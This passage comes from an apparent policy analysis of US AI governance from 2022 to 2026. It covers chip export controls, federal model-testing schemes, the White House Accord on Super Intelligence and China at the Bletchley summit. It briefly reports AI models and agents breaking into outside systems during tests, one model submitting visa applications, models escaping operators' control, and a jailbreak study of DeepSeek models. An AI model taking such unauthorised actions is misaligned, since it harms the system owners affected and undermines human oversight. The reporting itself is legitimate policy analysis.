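WIRED traced the 2022 controls to a small group of officials, some with an interest in catastrophic risks from technology, according to Transformer's retelling. The officials had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House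 technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, gave money to CSET and is Transformer's main funder.

The idea behind the controls had similar origins. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the controls who has also written with Graylin, traces them partly to "compute governance", the proposal to manage AI's development by controlling access to computing hardware. Safety researchers began developing it as a defence against misuse by anyone. According to the essay, their attention shifted in 2021 and 2022 to the risk that China might misuse AI or reach AGI first. If so, people who started with hazard framing ended up supporting a policy built on rivalry framing.

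This history makes it plausible that concern about catastrophe helped produce the controls, but it is far from proof. WIRED's account identifies people who worked on the policy and what they had studied before, but it doesn't establish that they wanted chip controls as a safety measure. The bureau's summary of its reasons for the 2022 rule mentions weapons and surveillance but not accidents or loss of control. The controls also had a precedent unrelated to AI safety. In a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Biden's head of export controls pointed to continuity with the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei, a Chinese technology company. A government with no interest in catastrophic risk might have issued much the same rule.

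According to Transformer, senior officials became more concerned after ChatGPT's release that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it a lasting advantage. In January 2025, after private conversations with Biden's team, Axios's reporters described all of the team's moves as designed to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". This fits the other evidence about the team's priorities, but officials who are leaving office naturally tend to describe a varied record as a single plan.

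The diffusion framework, issued the same month, had more mixed aims than the Axios report suggests. BIS argued that national security required technological leadership, but it also warned that terrorists might obtain a model's weights and that AI could help people without expertise make biological weapons. Those dangers would exist even if China had no AI industry. One benefit BIS listed for releasing the technology in stages was "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest chip clusters spread around the world. The bureau's summary of its reasons for the 2022 controls includes no such explicit safety purpose. Even in the framework, it takes up one sentence of a long explanation that is mostly about keeping the technology away from hostile governments and other dangerous users.

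### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a strategy for using chip controls in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, the research organisation that Matheny had left government to run. A group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping important chips from its rivals. Once the group was far enough ahead, it could offer authoritarian countries a share in AI's benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a coalition with superior AI-enabled armed forces.

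In that form the strategy is mainly about which governments will hold power. The case for safety also depends on Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader can slow down without being overtaken. Chip controls suit this purpose because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. If the controls keep a rival two years behind, the leader could spend some months testing a model and still release it first.

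Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips has held Chinese companies back. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2025 that if the Chinese company DeepSeek had unlimited computing power, "they might become a closer competitor". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has lobbied for the controls, but the claim is reasonable given how much computing power training a model takes.

Critics doubt that the lead is long enough to be useful. DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls, and Abiri's figures also suggest a shrinking lead. When The Wire China put a similar point to Estevez in 2026, he replied that the purpose of export controls would "degrade over time" and that a country has to keep advancing its own technology. Controls that lose their effect may still be worth having, but his answer weakens the safety argument for them, because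 a country that has to keep moving quickly to preserve its lead has little time for caution.

Companies may also use any lead they have to go faster. Under Amodei's strategy, the allies would develop AI quickly as well as restrict chips, and the chip rules do not require American companies to slow down or test their models while Chinese companies are short of hardware. The Cairo Review's essay quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He could answer that once a race has begun, democracies are safer ahead than behind. That would justify the controls, but the time they gain would improve safety only if someone chose to use it for that purpose.

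The controls may shorten the lead in the long run by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. The essay points to Huawei's effort to remake the country's chip supply chain. This objection gained weight in 2026, when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China and Beijing admitted them only under case-by-case licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that a limited number were arriving and that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. China had wanted chip independence since long before 2022, but the controls created a shortage that Chinese chipmakers could fill and showed Chinese buyers that the United States might cut off their supplies.

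A growing lead can also make the rival more hostile, which in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues can cancel out the lead's benefit to safety. The controls have become a grievance in US-Chinese diplomacy. The Cairo Review essay raises the possibility that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. This is speculation, but Beijing would be acting on the same belief that makes a lead seem worth having, that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive advantage.

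### Winning by selling

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the diffusion framework. The administration said the framework would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. BIS stopped enforcing it while working on a replacement.

The new administration had a different idea of how to beat China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Countries that build their AI industries on Nvidia chips and American software will probably keep buying them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers. Sacks applied the argument to China too: he would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China an incentive to make its own chips.

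This view fits with doubts about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If no one is about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI, a government has less reason to deny its rival chips and more reason to compete for customers. Nvidia, which would earn a great deal of money from selling abroad, had long made a similar case, arguing that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

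The administration's policy toward China changed several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 is useful mainly for running already-trained models, so supporters of the controls had seen it as the last important gap in them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing score and would have been well over even the 2022 limit.

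On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licensing records, which revealed the scale of the licensing. He announced the release in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had applied to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), 150,000 of those were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after they had received approval.

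The diffusion framework would have limited Switzerland and India to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless their data centres won special approval. Within a year of withdrawing the framework, the same bureau had approved more than seventeen times that many chips for China, though some may be less powerful than an H100.

Far fewer chips had arrived than the US had approved. The published approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and were labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls for the Trump administration, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing's own licensing explains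 part of the gap. American reluctance seems a less likely cause, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

In late 2026, the United States still requires licences for advanced chips going to China but grants many of them, and China limits how many chips it lets in. Rivalry framing has supported every stage of this policy. Biden's officials cited China when they restricted chips, Sacks cited China when he defended selling them, and Mast published the names of buyers that the Pentagon associates with China's military. A government's policy is therefore hard to predict from its belief that America must win. Officials who expect AGI soon and think it will be decisive tend to favour restrictions, while those who expect a long commercial contest tend to favour sales,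 and companies press for whichever policy suits their business.

### What happened to the safety provisions

The chip limits on China are protective measures that affect who can build powerful AI and how quickly. They do not make a model trained in California less likely to cause an accident. If the controls prevent some harm inside China, such as surveillance, they do so by reducing the supply of AI there, without making it safer.

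The diffusion framework came closer to safety:

| Part of the framework | Safety provision or protective measure? |
|---|---|
| Limits on chips outside the allied countries | Mostly protective: they kept the largest clusters in trusted places |
| Licences and secure storage for model weights | Both: they guarded against rival states, and against terrorists who might remove a model's safeguards |
| Responsibility for preventing human rights abuses | Safety provision against misuse |
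| Time to develop "safety mitigations" before AI spread | A safety aim, with no duty on any company to develop them |

Even at its strongest, the framework could have let a developer follow every rule and still release an unsafe system. None of the nineteen sets of guidelines for overseas data centres required anyone to test whether a model could help build a weapon or might escape its operators' control. The AI Safety Institute was to compare models' capabilities so that exporters would know which ones needed a licence, but it gained no power to hold back a dangerous model. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet without new restrictions.

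Security framing nevertheless gave these provisions a legal basis they would otherwise have lacked. Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed the Commerce Department to restrict technology on national-security grounds, so BIS could regulate model weights without a new law. The weights control and the rule against abusive uses therefore count as provisions that security framing carried through. It is less clear how much of the legal authority depended on rivalry in particular, because BIS could have cited terrorism alone.

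The same legal basis made the provisions easy to remove, and a new administration withdrew them without a vote in Congress. Its public reasons concerned the effects of the whole framework on innovation and diplomacy. It could have dropped the limits on chips for friendly countries, which had caused most of the diplomatic trouble, and kept the security standards for model weights. Instead, it announced the withdrawal of everything together, which suggests that it gave little separate consideration to the parts that served safety.

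It is less certain whether rivalry framing displaced those parts. Sacks's theory of winning through sales gave the administration a China-based reason to remove barriers to exports, and the timing fits. The timing also fits a new president's wish to undo a rule his predecessor had issued in his last week in office, lobbying by Nvidia and other technology companies, and a broader dislike of regulation. Any of these might have been enough. The part of the Biden controls that survived was the chip limits on China, which had the weakest claim to being safety provisions.

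## Government safety testing under national security authority, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, US presidents have relied mainly on national-security powers to check frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Joe Biden used a defence law to make companies report their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that requirement on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but he kept the government's small testing institute, renamed it and narrowed its role. In 2026 his administration added classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary agreement with six companies. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to test a model before releasing it.

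### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned jobs, privacy and civil rights, but its strictest provisions applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023).

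The commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing such models to report:

1. their training plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
2. who held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

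The order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote testing guidance, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting provisions gave officials no power to delay a release.

For the time being, a model counted if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that the Bureau of Industry and Security later used for its control on weights. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any data centre with fast internal connections that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full capacity, such a data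 centre would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. No publicly known model had used 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023, so Biden's main threshold applied to future models.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president make industry supply what the armed forces needed. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had often used that power to survey defence suppliers. Biden probably used the act for his AI order because Congress had given him no other way to make AI companies share their safety results. The order's stated purpose was to verify that the country would have a continuous supply of "safe, reliable,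 and effective AI", including for national defence. On that reasoning, a model that deceives its operators is a defective product in a supply the country depends on.

The order's reporting provisions framed AI as a security issue, but mostly as a hazard, since they do not mention China. The order's general principles include a promise to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". A separate part of the order deals more clearly with foreign adversaries. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. This protective measure needed a different law from the reporting provisions, and Biden based it on a standing national emergency over foreign hacking, as he explained to Congress in the US House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

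### The objection to using a defence law

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised Biden for using a Cold War law to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI companies. It argued that broad social worries, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven his order. That is a fair description of the whole order, but the reporting requirement covered weapons, hacking and loss of control, which are much closer to defence. A stronger form of the objection is that Congress wrote the law to keep factories supplying the military, and Biden was using it to supervise commercial products indefinitely. A future president could stretch it just as far for a purpose that Biden's supporters would dislike.

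The legal question was never decisively tested, because the Commerce Department had not finalised its reporting rule when Trump took office. The department began demanding information from developers in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring them to report every quarter. It argued that industries essential to defence were coming to depend on these models. The comment period closed in October.

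Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rivalry with China is at most a partial explanation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised repeal because, it said, the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day that were unrelated to AI. Three days later he signed a new AI order that made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy. The dominance argument therefore appeared in a presidential order only after the reporting requirement had ended, although Trump may already have had it in mind.

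### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, while the reporting rule was still in draft, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum that made the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to examine whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the creation of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would run classified tests of cyber threats. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would cover nuclear and radiological risks.

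Biden's officials used rivalry framing much more openly in the memorandum than in the 2023 order. They warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it both adopted AI quickly and ensured that American AI was safe. In this argument, safety helps a country compete because soldiers and intelligence analysts will not use a system they cannot trust.

That argument gave testing a national-security justification that a later administration could keep, but it did not create the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute two months earlier. By the end of 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart had jointly published results from voluntary tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

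### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud, with a new team on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had tried to turn discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The timing suggests Kyle wanted a name that would appeal to Washington, but there is no other evidence for this. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

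In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign adversaries' AI, look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in their models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

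| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| US: risks | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; models acting maliciously on their own | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; flaws and influence in adversaries' models |
| US: budget | $10 million in its first year | $10 million a year |
| US: published work | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; draft guidance on misuse | Tests of Chinese models in 2025; publication stopped in 2026 |
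| UK: risks | Misuse; effects on society; security of AI systems; loss of control | Misuse, including crime; security of AI systems; loss of control; no focus on bias |
| UK: budget | £100 million to start | About eight times the US figure each year |

When the British government renamed its institute, it kept loss of control on the agenda. Lutnick left loss of control off his list of examples, but he introduced the list with "such as", so CAISI could continue working on it. The loss of bias as a topic affected testing less than the political argument over it implied, because the joint reports of 2024 had examined biological, cyber and software abilities, not whether the models treated groups of people fairly. The larger change was in what the government asked of outside researchers. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected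 of the institute's research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

The two renamings narrowed testing for different reasons. Kyle relied mainly on hazard framing, warning about what criminals and terrorists might do with any powerful model. Lutnick used more rivalry framing, which affected CAISI's work. Its most prominent publication of 2025 compared models from China's DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. The report gave useful safety information to anyone choosing a model. It also suited CAISI's role, which now included promoting American AI, but American developers could learn little from it about the dangers of their own next models.

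### Testing in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared a race for global dominance and presented winning it as a national-security and economic imperative, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. The plan put CAISI, working with developers, in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It called on agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work. It also recommended a research programme on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work internally, so loss of control remained part of federal policy even though it was not on CAISI's list of risks.

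The White House argued in the plan that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models show what adversaries will soon have, so the government should study them early. This is the clearest case in this history of the rivalry being used to argue for a safety provision. The argument gives even officials who trust American companies a reason to test their models.

This argument justifies testing a model to learn what a rival may soon be able to do, but not holding the model back, because a delay would use up the lead over rivals that makes this preview possible. The plan's recommendations likewise have the government evaluate models and let developers decide whether to release them. These were only recommendations, and Congress still had to fund them. By late 2026, CAISI's budget had not grown.

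### Classified tests of hacking ability

Trump's next step came in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. It responded to models that could find and exploit flaws in software, and it ordered agencies to strengthen their own defences as well as to test AI. The section on testing, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities.
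2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them.
4. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks can fix their systems before attackers have similar tools.

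Developers take part voluntarily. The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order asked for 90 days of access, and that the White House dropped it about two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted to see what advanced models could do without creating an approval process. Cutting 60 days of access between the drafts measurably weakened a safety provision. Industry pressure is the reported cause, and neither publication says that the companies won by citing China.

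The final text contains both kinds of security framing. The government wanted tests because models that can hack are a hazard. The order's opening paragraphs also attribute American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promise to enhance "our global AI dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) similarly lists global leadership alongside cybersecurity among the order's aims. The belief that light regulation leads to dominance could explain why the government made testing voluntary, but a general dislike of regulation could explain it equally well.

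Trump's order also gave the NSA the decisive role, whereas Biden's memorandum had placed the agency alongside a civilian institute that published its results. Under Trump's order, the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, was only one of several officials to be consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document or disclose how the tests would measure models or when companies would begin using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Weeks earlier, AI agents had broken into companies' systems without being instructed to, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

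In September, groups that favour AI regulation asked Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

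Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tests could teach attackers useful techniques and let developers train their models to pass. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which companies take part, how it chooses trusted partners and what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. Securitization theory predicts this kind of excessive secrecy.

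In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the access to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would preserve secrecy, but the NSA would no longer be the only judge of its own work.

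CAISI became less visible over the same months. An Associated Press investigation published by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money. The former officials spoke anonymously and had left the government, so their account is weaker evidence than the missing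 publications, which had led Congress to ask questions in August.

The British institute had the larger budget and the more experienced testers, but it too depended on companies' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

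### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to establish four layers of checks:

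1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes problems.

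*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no legal requirements, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

Fear of the technology itself best explains the accord. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents. The accord's clause on unintended hacking closely matches those events. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump also invoked the rivalry that day, promising to preserve America's lead over China. When reporters asked about guardrails, he said there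 should be "tremendous self-regulation". Protecting the lead over China gave him a reason to let the companies regulate themselves, but he had resisted new AI rules in general, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer an accord to a law.

The three main federal schemes differ most in who judges the results:

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
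| What companies do | Report training plans, security and test results | Give the government early access to models | Set up controls, auditors and board oversight |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models acting against their makers' intentions |
| Who judges the results | The company tests; the Commerce Department receives the results | The NSA | The company's own auditors and board |

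Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, would help lead it, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It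 has until mid-February 2027 to finish its work.

The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Loss of control had been absent from Lutnick's 2025 list and the June 2026 cyber tests, but it returned to the federal agenda after models had visibly escaped their operators' control.

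On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. Each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Musk's company takes part as SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published dates make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor but not how good the audit is, and each company will choose its own auditor.

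### Whether narrowing saved testing or hollowed it out

One argument that narrowing saved government testing is that Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, with its provisions on civil rights, workers and reporting, yet kept an institute that Biden had created and that no general AI law protected. Officials who disliked the word "safety" could still accept tests for hacking and weapons. Those tests also address some of the worst harms AI could cause, so keeping them may have been worth giving up work on bias. The Action Plan's preview argument suggests that rivalry with China helped to justify keeping the tests. Industry support is another explanation, since companies gain from having one credible federal tester, and OpenAI publicly asked for more funding for CAISI.

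The opposing case is that the United States kept the appearance of government testing while handing most of the responsibility back to the companies. The compulsory reports have ended. An intelligence agency oversees the main new tests, which cover one kind of risk, and publishes nothing about them. The civilian institute has no permanent leader or current publications. Developers can decline to take part, and when they do take part, the public cannot learn whether their models passed.

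Britain's experience suggests that the narrower mandate did not cause most of the damage. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name and bias from its priorities, but it kept a much larger budget and continued to publish and to work on loss of control. The American institute had only $10 million even before it was renamed, and its turnover of directors has no evident connection to China. The secrecy is easier to trace to security framing, because the June 2026 order made the tests classified and gave the NSA the power to judge them.

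Britain is an imperfect comparison because its government is not trying to beat China to the most capable models and has fewer large AI companies lobbying it. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that rivalry discouraged stronger testing in Washington. The evidence does support the more limited finding that security framing helped the American tests survive in a narrower form, and that most of what the government has added since was a response to hazards, including the break-ins of 2026.

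## China at the Bletchley Park summit and the summits after it

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China over the objections of prominent members of his Conservative Party. China signed the summit's declaration on AI's risks, but it was not part of the agreement on testing models that a smaller group of governments and AI companies reached the next day. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete safety commitments.

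### The decision to invite China

Sunak first described the summit as open to "like-minded" countries. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise it as Sunak's representative, recalled months later that the government had decided early on to invite China too. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he said an international discussion of AI governance would not have been credible without China.

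Several participants at a workshop described in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* had similarly suggested that the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. They thought the G7, the OECD and meetings led by the United States would probably exclude China by default, as the Global Partnership on AI had in practice, and that the UN might be too slow. They also argued that if China neglected AI safety, every other country could suffer.

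Clifford and some of his colleagues went to Beijing before the summit and found that they were "pushing on an open door". The Beijing Academy of AI gave them a presentation on AI risks, including models copying themselves without human help and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The list was much the same as the one Western safety researchers use, though Clifford didn't know how much of it the Chinese researchers had taken from them.

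It is harder to establish what Britain's allies thought. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short summary of a news report, describes resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union, but it names no officials. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the invitation "a very big call" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* and presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent. Whatever reservations Washington had, Vice President Kamala Harris attended, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the opening stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology.

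### The argument in London

In September 2023, news broke that police had arrested a British parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. On 16 September, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns* that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half of the meeting. Three days later, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China had been invited. He argued that the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", as Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*.

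A member of parliament asked the science department how it had assessed the effect of inviting China on national security. The department's reply of 17 October, in the UK Parliament's *China* (2023), mentions no such assessment. It repeats Cleverly's argument almost word for word, adds that the risks of advanced AI are international by nature, and concludes that the invitation was "in our national interest".

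Ministers were therefore answering a security objection with another security argument. They used hazard framing, arguing that a government worried about biological or cyber attacks on its own citizens had reason to talk to every country that might build powerful AI. They could make this argument without speaking well of China. On the day Cleverly confirmed the invitation, Sunak's spokesman called China an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge".

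Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to urge him to withdraw China's invitation because Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security" (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, 2023). She noted that Britain had already decided to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks over similar concerns, and she thought no reasonable person would expect China to honour what it agreed. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*).

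Some critics of China supported inviting it to the summit. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy toward Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might use the summit to learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had started.

Truss's point about broken promises would have been a strong objection to a treaty in which Britain gave something up in return for Chinese restraint. It was a weaker objection to a non-binding declaration, which China would gain little by ignoring. Her concern about repression was well founded, but excluding China from a two-day meeting would not have reduced surveillance there. Martin similarly argued that China's AI development would have continued at the same pace without an invitation.

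Sunak defended inviting China in a speech on 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading powers. He admitted he could not be certain China would come. The United States had tightened its chip controls nine days earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

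### What China signed and what it did not

Wu attended, and on 1 November China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they recognised that people might lose control of systems whose aims did not match human intent.

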